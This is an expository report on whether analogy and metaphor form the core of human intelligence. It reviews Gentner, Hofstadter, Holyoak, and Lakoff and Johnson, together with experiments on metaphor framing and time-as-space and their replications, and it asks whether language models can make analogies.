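# Analogy and Metaphor as the Kernel of Human Intelligence, and Whether Learning Machines Have Them

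## What are analogy and metaphor, and what would make them the kernel of intelligence?

An analogy is a match between two situations based on shared relations rather than shared appearance. A metaphor describes one thing in words that belong to another, as when people call time a thief. Philosophers have linked the two since Aristotle, who traced metaphor to analogy in his *Poetics*, and psychologists have used analogy puzzles to measure intelligence since the early twentieth century. Some cognitive scientists hold that seeing one thing in terms of another is the central ingredient of human intelligence, a view called the kernel claim in this report. Critics of machine learning add that trained computer models lack this ability and only copy patterns from their training examples.

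### Water in a pipe

Teachers often explain electric current by comparing it to water in a pipe. Plumbing is the source, the familiar situation that the analogy draws on, and the circuit is the target, the new situation to which the student applies it. A mapping assigns each element of the source to its counterpart in the target. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, laid out the mapping roughly like this:

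| Plumbing (source) | Circuit (target) |
|---|---|
| pipe | wire |
| pump | battery |
| narrow stretch of pipe | resistor |
| water pressure | voltage |
| flow rate | current |
| flow rises with pressure | current rises with voltage |
| flow falls as the pipe narrows | current falls as resistance grows |

The explanation is in the bottom two rows, which state relations between two or more things. Being wet, transparent or cold is an attribute, a property of one thing alone. Attributes don't carry over, so nobody who follows the comparison expects a wire to be wet. Together, the relations in the two rows are a rough version of Ohm's law, I = V/R, where I is the current, V the voltage and R the resistance.

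A plumbing system and an electrical circuit have relational similarity, meaning that their parts relate to one another in similar ways, but almost no surface similarity, which is likeness in objects, words or looks. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the reverse case of a dishwasher and a clothes dryer, which may look a good deal alike but work quite differently. Two dishwashers have both kinds of similarity.

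Gentner and Gentner tested whether the comparison affects how students reason or only gives them handy vocabulary. They used circuits that people cannot solve by talking about "flow". Two batteries connected side by side (in parallel) drive the same current as one battery, while two resistors in parallel let through more current than one. Someone who pictures electricity as water should find the batteries easier, because two tanks at the same height produce no more pressure than one. Someone who pictures it as a crowd pushing through gates should find the resistors easier, because two gates side by side let more people through.

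Of 36 students who knew little physics, seven used the water picture throughout and eight used the crowd. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did the opposite. Fifteen people who had picked their own analogies are weak evidence, so the researchers also taught the pictures to 18 beginners, with more mixed results. In the crowd group, 93 percent of answers had the current holding steady or rising with parallel resistors, against 63 percent in the water groups. When only a rise was accepted, the gap was too small to rule out chance. The water-tank picture did not give the expected advantage on batteries. The students' answers about plumbing suggested that many of them did not know how side-by-side tanks behave, and an analogy can carry over only what a person already understands about its source.

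Psychologists commonly split the process into four stages, which *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping* (2021) lists as retrieval, mapping, inference and schema induction. In the circuit example, they work like this.

- Noticing a source: a student puzzled by a circuit thinks of plumbing.
- Mapping: the student pairs battery with pump, wire with pipe, and so on.
- Drawing an inference: a stronger pump pushes more water through the same pipe, so a stronger battery should push more current through the same wire.
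- Keeping a schema: the student drops the details of both cases and keeps the general pattern, a push driving a flow against resistance, which also fits heat passing through a wall.

Gentner and Smith add a check on the result, since an analogy can mislead. For example, comparing electric current to water wrongly suggests that current pours out of a cut wire as water pours out of a cut pipe. Researchers have built several rival models of the mapping stage. The first stage is unnecessary when a teacher or a test supplies both situations, as most tests do. Calling up a useful source without a prompt, known as spontaneous noticing, is a separate skill and needs its own tests.

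### How metaphor relates to analogy

Analogy is a form of reasoning and metaphor a form of language, but many metaphors are based on an analogy. Aristotle's "old age is the evening of life" expresses the analogy "old age is to life as evening is to day", but leaves the hearer to supply "day".

Ichien and Holyoak (2026), in *Beyond Analogy*, used this form to build metaphors and analogies with identical structure, and asked people to rate, produce and complete them. People rated both kinds higher when the relations matched. A sound analogy was necessary for a good metaphor, but not sufficient. For example, Aristotle's four terms can be rearranged into day : evening :: life : old age, which is still a valid analogy, but "day is the life of evening" tells a hearer little about days. The successful metaphors placed a specific thing (old age) inside a broader and more familiar domain (life) and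 described it with a broader term (evening), constraints that did not apply to plain analogies.

Those experiments covered only metaphors of the form "A is the C of B". Others make the comparison through a verb, as in "our attention is being fracked". In *The Career of Metaphor*, Bowdle and Gentner proposed that people treat a new metaphor as a comparison and a familiar one as a category. Someone who has often heard "my job is a jail" may simply classify the job as a confining place. If they are right, a person can understand a familiar metaphor without working out an analogy, and presumably a machine can too, so familiar metaphors are poor evidence of whether either uses analogy.

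A conceptual metaphor is a habit of thinking of one domain in terms of another, and it can underlie many phrases. English speakers, for example, talk about time in terms of space when they say that the holidays will soon be here and that exams come after them. Gentner and Gentner's question about electricity applies to these broader metaphors too, since the habit might shape how people think about time or might only supply the words.

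### Four readings of the kernel claim

"Analogy is the kernel of human intelligence" has at least four readings, and evidence that settles one can leave the others untouched.

(a) *All thinking is analogy.* In *Presidential Lectures*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objects to treating analogy-making as one special variety of reasoning. MillerComm Lecture Series' *Analogy as the Core of Cognition* (2006), the announcement of one of his talks, states that every concept grows out of analogies that reach back to early childhood. Evidence against this reading would be thinking that works without analogy, such as a calculation done purely by rule, or otherwise normal reasoning in a patient who has lost the ability to make analogies. Much also depends on how broadly analogy is defined. In The MIT Press Reader's interview *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, the psychologist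 Keith Holyoak describes someone who enjoys a first mango and expects to enjoy the next one because it looks the same. Holyoak considers this ordinary similarity, and for him analogy begins where the objects stop looking alike. On his definition, a great deal of everyday thought is not analogy, so reading (a) is false. A definition broad enough to include the mango makes reading (a) much easier to defend, but it also makes it hard to say what observation could count against it.

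(b) *Analogy is what only humans have.* Holyoak (2025), in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, writes that no other living species can grasp that blindness relates to sight much as poverty relates to wealth. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, concludes that analogical ability does not appear to be unique to humans, because chimpanzees and bonobos pass some relational tasks. These views are closer than they sound, because Holyoak means relations that a thinker can consider and talk about explicitly, while Gentner means any ability to match relations and agrees that humans are better at it. The useful evidence comes from tasks where an animal must choose by relation despite a look-alike object that draws it towards the wrong answer. A computer that makes analogies would not affect Holyoak's claim, which compares humans only with other forms of biological intelligence. Even if analogy were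 unique to humans, that would not make it the kernel of intelligence, since some things only humans do are not central to it.

(c) *Analogy is how humans learn abstract ideas.* Gentner and Smith say it is often the most effective way for people to learn a new relational abstraction. In their example, a student compares a bathtub, where water rises as long as more runs in than drains out, with the atmosphere, where carbon dioxide builds up as long as emissions exceed removal. The student can learn the general idea of a stock and its flows from the comparison and then apply it to cash. Teaching experiments bear directly on this reading, especially those in which one group compares two cases and another studies the same cases one at a time. Gentner cites a study in which middle-school pupils learned algebra better when they explicitly compared worked examples. Such results show that comparison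 helps, but not that people have no other way to learn abstract ideas. The strong form of (c) requires that second claim, which is very hard to test because no one can raise a child who never compares anything.

(d) *No machine can be generally intelligent without analogy.* This could be false even if (a), (b) and (c) were all true of people, because a machine might reach the same abilities by other means. A system that handled a wide range of unfamiliar problems but failed well-made analogy tests would refute it. A system that did well at both would be consistent with (d) without proving it. To conclude that today's learning machines fall short, the critics also need the premise that these machines cannot make analogies, and most experiments on AI systems test that premise rather than (d).

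### What a language model is

The machines at issue are mostly neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train a network, developers give it an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece, given the words so far. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and to reason through problems in steps. Nobody programs a rule for solving analogies into these systems.

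Many people were surprised that such training produces anything beyond plausible-sounding sentences. Holyoak offers a simple explanation of how it might. The people who wrote the training text knew grammar, knew which events are likely and which are absurd, and used analogies and metaphors all the time. A network predicts their words better if its weights come to encode some of the regularities behind those words, including relations.

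The critics' alternative is statistical matching, answering by similarity to training examples without representing the relation that makes the answer right. Analogy and statistical matching can produce the same correct answer, so a test has to be designed to tell them apart.

### The test formats

Psychologists tested people with analogy puzzles long before anyone gave the puzzles to a computer. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) recounts that Charles Spearman's early theory of intelligence rested on the "eduction of relations and correlates", which means working out the relation between two things and then finding the thing that completes a second pair. In 1977, Robert Sternberg used analogy items to study the elementary steps of intelligent thought. Holyoak also cites the educational psychologist Richard Snow, whose team found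 that people who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others, and that some of the strongest correlations involve analogy tests. This is why psychologists treat analogy tests as good measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about novel situations. However, the correlation holds among people, and it does not show that analogy causes the other abilities or that a machine with a high analogy score has the abilities that go with that score in a human.

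Three formats recur, and the oldest is the four-term analogy, such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?" Sternberg's model, which Gentner summarises, has five steps. The solver encodes the terms, infers the relation between the first two (blindness is the lack of sight), maps the first term onto the third, applies the relation to the third, and responds with "wealth". The format's weakness is that a solver could reach "wealth" by association, without considering blindness, because the word also appears near "poverty" in ordinary writing.

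Letter-string analogies limit the help that word meanings can give. If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people say ijl, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Because the ordinary alphabet is common in training text, researchers also write counterfactual variants, which change one convention of a familiar task so that memorised answers fail. Long and colleagues illustrate theirs with an invented alphabet that runs m, q, a, t, z. If mqa becomes mqt in that alphabet, then qat becomes qaz by the same rule. A solver that uses the usual order would answer qau.

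Matrix puzzles show a grid with one cell missing, and the solver has to work out the rule that governs the rows and columns. The best-known set, Raven's Progressive Matrices, uses abstract figures. A version in digits might have the rows 3 5 7 and 2 4 6, followed by 4 6 and a blank, where the answer is 8. Holyoak's laboratory wrote similar digit matrices to test early language models, which could not process pictures. The researchers made the problems new because they could not check which published puzzles the training text contained.

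## Is every act of thought an analogy, as Hofstadter holds?

Hofstadter thinks people make analogies many times a second without noticing, whereas psychologists who set analogy puzzles treat analogy as an occasional, deliberate task. He made the case in an essay, *Analogy as the Core of Cognition* (2001), and again at book length with the psychologist Emmanuel Sander. He argues that recognising anything takes inexact matching, that such matching is analogy, that every concept is therefore a bundle of analogies, and that thinking consists of moving from one bundle to another. Few people would dispute that recognition takes inexact matching, but calling that matching analogy is questionable.

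### From recognition to thought

When a person sees a duck, the eye takes in millions of points of light. No two ducks, and no two views of one duck, produce the same points, so the brain cannot be looking up an exact copy. It has to match what it sees to something in memory that differs in many ways, and Hofstadter calls this analogy-making in its purest form. The senses are not essential to analogy-making. Someone reads in a newspaper that one group has violently driven another out of a region and thinks of the phrase "ethnic cleansing", although the article never uses it. The same thought would have come from hearing the article or reading it in Braille.

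Hofstadter and Sander, in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), find the same process in a visit to an unfamiliar block of flats. The visitor presses a lift button they have never seen before, relying on their experience of thousands of others, and upstairs meets a large dog and relies on their experience of earlier dogs. Calling the animal a dog lets the visitor infer that it may bite and that it has a stomach, even though they can't see the stomach. In the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview*, Hofstadter's research group describes a smooth scale that runs from recognising the colour red, through recognising a mess in the back of a car and a mess in a friend's love life, to seeing the irony when a surgeon dies of the disease she used to cure.

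The word "shadow" is Hofstadter's example of how one concept spreads. In the ordinary sense, an object blocks light and leaves a dark patch. The desert in Oregon east of the Cascade mountains lies in a rain shadow, and one could call the green circle under a tree after a snowfall a snow shadow. Hofstadter adds the population shadow of a war. He pictures humanity as a stream of people flowing down the years, in which millions of deaths act as an obstacle, so that some groups have far fewer births for decades. These four cases share one set of relations:

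| Case | What flows | What blocks it | What is missing behind the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shadow | light | an object | light on the ground |
| Rain shadow | rain | a mountain range | rain on the far side |
| Snow shadow | snow | a tree | snow under the branches |
| Population shadow | people, through the generations | deaths in a war | births in later decades |

Other uses fit less neatly. A girl who joins her school swimming team when her mother was an Olympic swimmer is "in the shadow of her mother". Perhaps the mother's fame blocks admiration as an object blocks light, but speakers understand the phrase without working that out. A man who has recovered from cancer may be "out of the shadow" of it, but it is hard to name anything that flows there as light does. Hofstadter thinks the concept of a shadow has blurred edges because people map one situation onto another, and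 he concludes that "a concept is a package of analogies".

Whole phrases can name categories in the same way. The Brooklyn Rail's favourable review of *Surfaces and Essences* quotes a passage on two idioms for giving away a secret. A gang member who reveals the gang's plans spills the beans, while a couple who tell friends about a pregnancy earlier than they had agreed let the cat out of the bag. Most speakers pick the right idiom without being able to state the difference.

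Concepts also grow by chunking, which means combining small concepts into a larger one and handling it as a single unit. An experienced chess player sees a few meaningful groups of pieces where a beginner sees clutter, and can therefore remember complicated positions for a long time. Hofstadter suspects that babies keep no memories of events because their concepts are too small to take in a whole event. He also suspects that the years seem to speed up because adults pack each one into fewer, larger chunks. Half in jest, he proposes that the *n*th year of life feels 1/*n* as long as the first, so that year 70 goes by twice as fast as year 35.

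Some chunks have no name. Hofstadter once stood at the far end of a long pier in a Danish fishing village, hoping a friend would spot him, when he could simply have walked the streets until they met. About fifteen years later he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. The obvious combinations had failed, so he tried starting with a silent *k*, as in "kn". Just as he saw that this clever idea was failing too, he remembered the pier. The streets correspond to the obvious combinations, and the pier to the silent *k*. This is an analogy by any definition, since a pier and an anagram have nothing in common on the surface.

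On this account, thinking is a loop. A chunk moves from long-term memory into short-term memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about. The person unpacks part of it and sees something that resembles another chunk, which comes up in turn. The loop has a direction because people favour certain concepts and look again when what they see makes them uncomfortable. Hofstadter expects readers to object that this is just associationism, the old doctrine that one idea leads to the next. He replies that in his loop people unpack and re-examine each chunk, and that what they find depends on what else is on their minds.

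### One mechanism or several?

Hofstadter and Sander claim that a single mechanism underlies everything from seeing a table to discovering general relativity. The fact that all these cases involve some likeness is not enough to establish this. Part of their evidence is the zeugma, a sentence that uses one word in two senses at once. "The asparagus tips and the potato dumplings were delicious" sounds ordinary. Replacing the dumplings with after-dinner jokes makes it sound slightly odd, and replacing them with the look of surprise on a friend's face makes it sound odder still. Because the oddness increases gradually, they see no point at which categorising stops and analogy begins.

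A gradual change in the result does not show that one mechanism produces it. A person can speed up smoothly from a stroll to a sprint, yet walking and running are different gaits. In *Beneath the surface*, his review of Hofstadter and Sander's book for *Nature*, Ball (2013) suggests checking more directly whether the same brain circuits are at work in each case, and complains that Hofstadter and Sander show no interest in doing so. He found their thesis convincing but wondered whether 500 pages of repetition would have convinced him even if it were false. He also notes that they describe how a child's idea of "mother" widens with experience but offer no evidence that children follow that path.

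Child development could show whether categorising and analogy are separate processes. In The MIT Press Reader interview, Holyoak says analogical thinking begins at about age three, long after babies begin to recognise familiar things. That gap would be hard to explain if the two were one process. However, Gentner cites studies in which infants already pick out a shared relation, so the ages don't settle whether the processes are separate.

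There is better evidence on remindings like the one about the pier. In laboratory studies, people mostly failed to recall a story that shared only relations with a new problem, and instead recalled stories that resembled it on the surface. Hofstadter and Sander objected that memorising materials for an experimenter is nothing like ordinary life. Gentner describes a 2015 study that met this objection by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to come up with a persuasive analogy for a scenario that matched a film's plot. 70 percent used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, and 30 percent did when it did not. So people do draw analogies from relations alone outside the memory laboratory, but surface resemblance more than doubled the rate. Hofstadter's loop allows for surface resemblance too, but a reminding like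 the pier seems to be an unusual step in it.

Some categories don't need inexact matching. Hofstadter and Sander grant that one can state exactly what all prime numbers have in common, which nobody can do for chairs or teapots. To find out whether 91 is prime, a person divides it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and finds that it is 7 × 13. Resemblance to known primes would mislead, because 91 looks like one. Hofstadter and Sander could answer that reading the digits takes recognition, and that most people's idea of division grows out of sharing sweets among children. Both points may be true, and analogy may be present somewhere in every act of thought, but the rule still decides whether 91 is prime. Intertwingled's *categories are connections*, a page of reading notes, quotes a line from Hofstadter and Sander's book saying that people can make decisions only by analogy. The example of 91 shows that this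 is too strong.

### The dilution objection

If recognising a cup is an analogy, then an image classifier makes analogies. A classifier is a neural network that developers train on labelled photographs, and it can name a cup that appears in none of them. Hofstadter's definition requires only such a link between something new and something stored, so critics who think learning machines lack analogy would be wrong by definition. Reading (d) of the kernel claim, that no machine can be generally intelligent without analogy, might still be true, but the requirement would be easy to meet, because a system that only names objects already meets it.

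In 2013, Hofstadter and Sander blamed the weakness of computers on their lack of categorisation through analogy. Translation was clumsy then, and search engines could find the phrase "in good faith" but not pages about the idea. Computers now translate fluently and search by meaning, so either they have acquired the core of thought or thought involves more than categorisation.

Reviewers also noticed this looseness in the claims about human thought. Ball asked whether expecting the future to be like the past is an analogy, whether a Freudian slip is one, and whether one could turn any mental process into an analogy by that very process. A New York Journal of Books review of *Surfaces and Essences* called the central claim shallow and "perhaps even a tautology", and objected that the book contains examples but no theories. The review in *Science*, as quoted by the library e-book service OverDrive,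 was much kinder, calling analogy "not the endpoint of understanding, but its indispensable beginning". Even that is weaker than the thesis, because it implies that understanding requires something beyond analogy. Hofstadter had conceded in his essay that the view might be "somewhat wrong", and remarked that good ideas often start by claiming too much.

Hofstadter's reply is that even if everything is an analogy, analogies can still be ranked by how abstract they are. His research group's scale from the colour red to the surgeon's death is such a ranking. Hofstadter and Sander add that people move up and down the levels as they need to. A diner keeps track of which glass is whose, and an hour later ignores the difference while loading the dishwasher. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't change levels this way, and it has no loop because it stops after naming the cup.

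These are good answers, but they weaken Hofstadter's position considerably. The surgeon's death ranks above the colour red because recognising the irony depends on how healer, patient and disease are related, and hardly at all on appearance. The ranking therefore relies on the difference between relational and surface similarity, which Hofstadter wanted to treat as a matter of degree. And if the classifier falls short because it has no loop, then it differs from a person in lacking memory and repeated attention, not in lacking analogy in his broad sense.

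### The narrower view

Gentner limits analogy to matches between relations, and lists signs of it that researchers can look for. People match elements one to one, prefer a connected system of relations to separate ones, and notice differences between things that play the same role in the two situations. The tree in the snow shadow and the mountain range in the rain shadow play the same role, so the difference between them stands out. A person can recognise a cup without showing any of these signs.

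Holyoak is stricter than Hofstadter and counts a comparison as an analogy only if it rests on explicit relations. His example in The MIT Press Reader is the proverb about two dogs that fight over a bone while a third runs off with it. The proverb also fits two companies that weaken each other competing for customers and let a rival win, because the relations are the same even though companies don't resemble dogs.

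Neither psychologist thinks analogy is a minor skill. Gentner, Holyoak and Kokinov (2001), in *The analogical mind*, the collection in which Hofstadter's essay appeared, allow that one can make a case for analogy as the very core of human cognition. Gentner and Forbus (2025) call it "a core mechanism in human cognition", which leaves room for others.

Hofstadter argued that this approach begins too late. *Mental Leaps*, a 1994 book by Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard, compares Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and declares them sour, with a rejected job applicant who decides that the job would have been boring. In their analysis, the two stories match mainly because the same chain of causes runs through both. Hofstadter objected that causes run through nearly every story, so they can't explain why these two belong together. The stories share frustration and self-deception, he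 argued, and the hard part is finding that core in a mass of detail about fur, vines, interviews and nerves. He said Holyoak and Thagard had already done this for the reader before their theory began. He made the same criticism of computer models that start from descriptions written by hand.

The complaint is fair, and finding the essence of a situation is part of comparing it with another. Self-deception matters in the fable when we compare it with the job applicant, but not when we compare it with an animal that simply gives up on food it can't reach. This shows that a sense for what is essential is part of making analogies between situations, but not that seeing a cup is an analogy. Hofstadter himself admired Holyoak and Thagard's scale of how abstractly an animal or a child grasps sameness, and such a scale is useful only if some thinkers don't reach the upper levels.

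Reading (a), that all thinking is analogy, therefore fails if analogy means a match between relations, because a person dividing 91 by 7 is thinking without making such a match. It may hold in Hofstadter's broader sense, but that sense also counts what the classifier does as analogy. The shadow examples better support a modest form of reading (c), in which analogy is one of the ways people build abstract ideas, since they show how a word for a dark patch on the ground can come to cover a desert and a missing generation. Even there, analogy may help people form a concept without being involved when they later use it. A weather forecaster who learned "rain shadow" as a technical term can apply it without thinking of light, as Bowdle and Gentner's account of familiar metaphors would predict. Readings (b) and (d), about animals and machines, are worth testing only on the narrower definition,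 because an animal or a machine can fail only that test.

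## Does abstract thought rest on metaphors from the body?

In Hofstadter's example, the word "shadow" spreads from light to rain and then to births. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that whole vocabularies spread this way, because people understand abstract things through more concrete ones.

Lakoff and Johnson began with ordinary speech. English speakers attack a claim, defend it and concede ground, as if an argument were a war. They say that a theory has foundations, needs support or has collapsed, as if it were a building. They say that winter lies ahead and a deadline approaches, as if time were space. Lakoff and Johnson found dozens of military phrases for argument that fit together, rather than a single stray idiom, and inferred that speakers think about argument partly as war.

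According to their theory, such phrases form systems, and people draw conclusions about the target from what they know of the source. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, illustrate this reasoning with two metaphors for a bad economy. Someone who thinks of it as a storm should conclude that nobody can control it, while someone who thinks of it as a disease should expect politicians to find a cure.

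Lakoff and Johnson's grounding claim is that conceptual metaphors begin in bodily experience. A child who pours milk into a glass sees the level rise as the amount grows, and they trace expressions such as "prices rise" to experiences like this. Casasanto's *Space for thinking* (2010) explores a similar idea, that the mind reuses its systems for perception and movement to think about things nobody can see or touch. Few people have fought in a war, but on this theory people understand war through simpler experiences such as pushing and struggling.

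### Crime as a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, worked out one pair of metaphors in enough detail to test the claim about reasoning. They first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for instance with a vaccine or lessons in hygiene. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. Applied to crime, the virus gives roughly this mapping:

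| Virus in a city (source) | Crime in a city (target) |
|---|---|
| the virus | criminal behaviour |
| infected people | offenders |
| people who might catch it | people who might turn to crime |
| contagion from person to person | people learning crime from those around them |
| poor hygiene | poverty and bad schools |
| tracing the outbreak to its source | looking for the root causes of crime |
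| vaccines and hygiene lessons | jobs, education and youth programmes |

Mapping crime onto contagious disease implies that crime in one district threatens the next, that preventing it is better than waiting for it, and that helping an offender protects everyone else. An epidemiologist in Chicago has run a crime-prevention programme on these lines, trying to stop crime from spreading between people as if it were tuberculosis.

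The disease metaphor has no counterpart for prison sentences, because nobody punishes a patient for being ill. It also has none for the idea that an offender chose to commit a crime or made money from it. In the beast metaphor, the police are hunters and the jail is a cage, so the metaphor gives no reason to ask how the animal became dangerous. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite a case in which police hunting a serial rapist kept information secret to set traps, when sharing it could have prevented some of the attacks. The criminal justice scholar who described the case blamed the hunting metaphor, though police can have other reasons for secrecy.

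### Does one word change what people recommend?

In the main experiment, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group and 56 percent of the virus group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, and the rest proposed social reform. Only 3 percent said that the metaphor had influenced them, and most said the statistics had.

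A second version changed only one word in the opening sentence, and the gap was nearly as large, with 71 percent recommending enforcement after "beast" and 54 percent after "virus". Thibodeau and Boroditsky then tested whether the word alone could have this effect by bringing hunting or medicine to mind. A new group gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, and the two halves recommended enforcement about equally often (64 and 65 percent). The metaphor affected which aspect of the problem people chose to investigate when it came in the report's first sentence, but had no detectable effect when it came in the last. The researchers concluded that a metaphor works by organising what people read after it.

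Their design had no neutral version, and the rest of the report contained many phrases that suited either metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a version that called crime "a problem" and a second text without the supporting phrases. Two of its four experiments also recorded people's preferences before reading. One experiment used 253 Dutch participants, and the others used 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. People who gave their preferences twice moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, by about the same amount whichever version they read. In the largest experiment, the average preference on a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement) was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain problem.

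The reply concerned how to classify one of the five policies that participants had ranked. Both teams had counted "develop neighborhood watch programs" as enforcement. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) asked a new sample to rate the policies from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Neighbourhood watch had scored 59 in 2011 and now scored 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, 876 people in all, and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. The effect returned but was small, with 34.0 percent of beast readers and 29.6 percent of virus readers choosing enforcement. Under the old coding, virus readers in the same data had leaned towards enforcement.

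The new ratings give a reason for the change, but a result is fragile if it reverses when one option is reclassified. Neighbourhood watch was also the only policy whose popularity clearly differed between the groups, as 32 percent of virus readers chose it, compared with 20 percent of beast readers. Welfare and jobs were slightly more popular among beast readers, although they ought to appeal to people thinking about a virus.

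Thibodeau and Boroditsky's other new experiment is more convincing because it offered only two options, police patrols and school reform, whose ratings had not shifted. Of 521 people, 61 percent of those who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, compared with 53 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. The 2011 paper had described the metaphor's influence as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but in this experiment the metaphor made a difference of about 8 percentage points and the gap between the parties was 22.

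Later work also suggests a small effect. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found the predicted difference among 115 people, but only after leaving out the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. Brugman and colleagues combined 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants in total, that compared metaphorical political messages with literal ones. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. It was 0.04, close to zero, in studies that varied only the metaphorical wording, and 0.22 in studies of messages built around a metaphorical idea, such as covering an election as a contest. Such coverage reports who is ahead rather than policies, so part of the larger effect may come from the different information.

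Even a large effect would have left much of Lakoff and Johnson's theory untested, because a reader can understand crime without any metaphor and still lean towards the solution that a vivid comparison suggests.

### Time as space

Time is a better test, because it is hard to talk about duration or order without spatial words. In 2001, Boroditsky tested whether speakers of different languages think about time differently. English speakers mostly use horizontal terms for time, while Mandarin speakers also use vertical ones. Participants saw a horizontal or vertical arrangement of objects and then judged a sentence such as "June comes earlier than August". English speakers were faster after the horizontal arrangement, and Chinese-English bilinguals were faster after the vertical one.

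The finding did not hold up. January and Kako (2007), in *Re-evaluating evidence for linguistic relativity*, report six failed attempts to reproduce the result for English speakers. *Do Chinese and English speakers think about time differently?* (2007) describes another failed replication. Tse and Altarriba (2008), in *Evidence Against Linguistic Relativity in Chinese and English*, found that bilinguals and English speakers both responded faster after the same kind of arrangement. Later researchers cite Boroditsky et al. (2011), which used a different test, as evidence that the two groups do differ, but the original experiment can't support that claim.

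An experiment that used no sentences has fared better. In Casasanto and Boroditsky's *Time in the mind* (2008), participants watched a line grow across a screen and vanish, then clicked a mouse to reproduce either its length or its duration. The two varied independently. People judged longer lines to have lasted longer, even though they were trying to ignore length, but a line's duration hardly affected their judgements of its length. In an early version of the task, length explained 82 percent of the variation left in time estimates once the true durations were averaged out, while duration explained 1 percent of the corresponding variation in length estimates. This asymmetry matches the way people talk, since they use length to describe time far more often than the reverse.

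*The long and small of it* (Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues, 2026) extended the task to Greek, in which a long night is normally a "big" night and a long time is "much" time. When English speakers compared the durations of two tones or dots, 85 percent of their answers used length words. In a second task, participants reproduced how long a drawn container took to fill with water. Irrelevant length distorted English speakers' estimates more, and irrelevant amount distorted Greek speakers' more. The pattern remained when a verbal task kept participants from putting the durations into words. After English speakers practised describing duration in the Greek way, they performed like Greek speakers.

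This is the best evidence here that a conceptual metaphor influences thought as well as speech, and the training experiment shows that wording can cause the difference. But it is harder to reconcile with the grounding claim. Casasanto and colleagues point out that rats, monkeys and newborn babies can tell short durations apart, so a sense of duration does not depend on spatial metaphor. They propose that everyone associates duration with both length and amount, and that a speaker's habitual phrases strengthen one association and weaken the other. The associations may therefore come from bodily experience, but their relative strength depends partly on language.

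The link between length and duration may not involve metaphor. Cai and Connell (2015) compare the metaphor account with a rival, in which the brain uses one general system to represent magnitudes, including length and duration. If so, neither is the source of the other, and each should interfere with the other. The lopsided interference in the line task counts against the simplest version of this view. But people can also judge length on a screen more accurately than a few seconds of time, and the more precise signal may have more influence on the less precise one.

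### What phrases can show about concepts

The psychologist Gregory Murphy objected in 1996 that the linguistic evidence is circular. Lakoff and Johnson infer that people think of argument as war from the military words people use for it, and then explain those words by saying that people think of argument as war. Kaplan makes a related point about languages. Russian has two basic words for blue where English has one. Without separate evidence about how Russian speakers think, saying that they therefore think about blue differently only restates the difference in vocabulary.

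Murphy had a simpler explanation for the phrases. Arguments and wars both have opponents, strategies and winners, so people easily use words for one to describe the other. They could store the two concepts separately and notice the similarity. He also asked how a concept could consist of its metaphors when they conflict. People talk about love as a journey, a war and a kind of madness, and no single thing has the structure of all three.

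The psychologist Raymond Gibbs replied that people use different metaphors for different aspects of a concept, and that experimental evidence avoids the circularity. The line and container experiments provide such evidence for duration, but they don't carry over to argument or love, for which Murphy's explanation remains at least as plausible. Murphy's explanation also fits the idea of analogy as a match between relations, since two situations must already share a structure before anyone can match them.

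Steven Pinker, another psychologist, raised a different problem in *The Stuff of Thought* (2007), which is that people know where their metaphors stop working. Readers of the Addison report know that nobody can cure burglary with a syringe, and they could not notice that mismatch unless they understood something about burglary that did not come from viruses. Lakoff and Johnson had allowed in 1999 that abstract concepts have a literal skeleton, but held that it is too thin to reason with until metaphors fill it out. That answers Pinker, but it changes the question from whether abstract thought rests on metaphors to how much metaphors add, and the answer probably differs from concept to concept.

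Bowdle and Gentner's "career of metaphor", in which comparisons become categories as they grow familiar, helps to explain why the phrases are such uncertain evidence. They tested the idea by comparing "A is like B", which invites comparison, with "A is B", which has the form of a category statement. People preferred the "like" form for new figures of speech and understood it faster. For familiar ones, preference shifted toward the "is" form, which people then understood faster. Bowdle and Gentner also sped up the change from comparison to category in the laboratory: after reading several new comparisons that used the same source in the same sense, people were more willing to accept that source in the "is" form.

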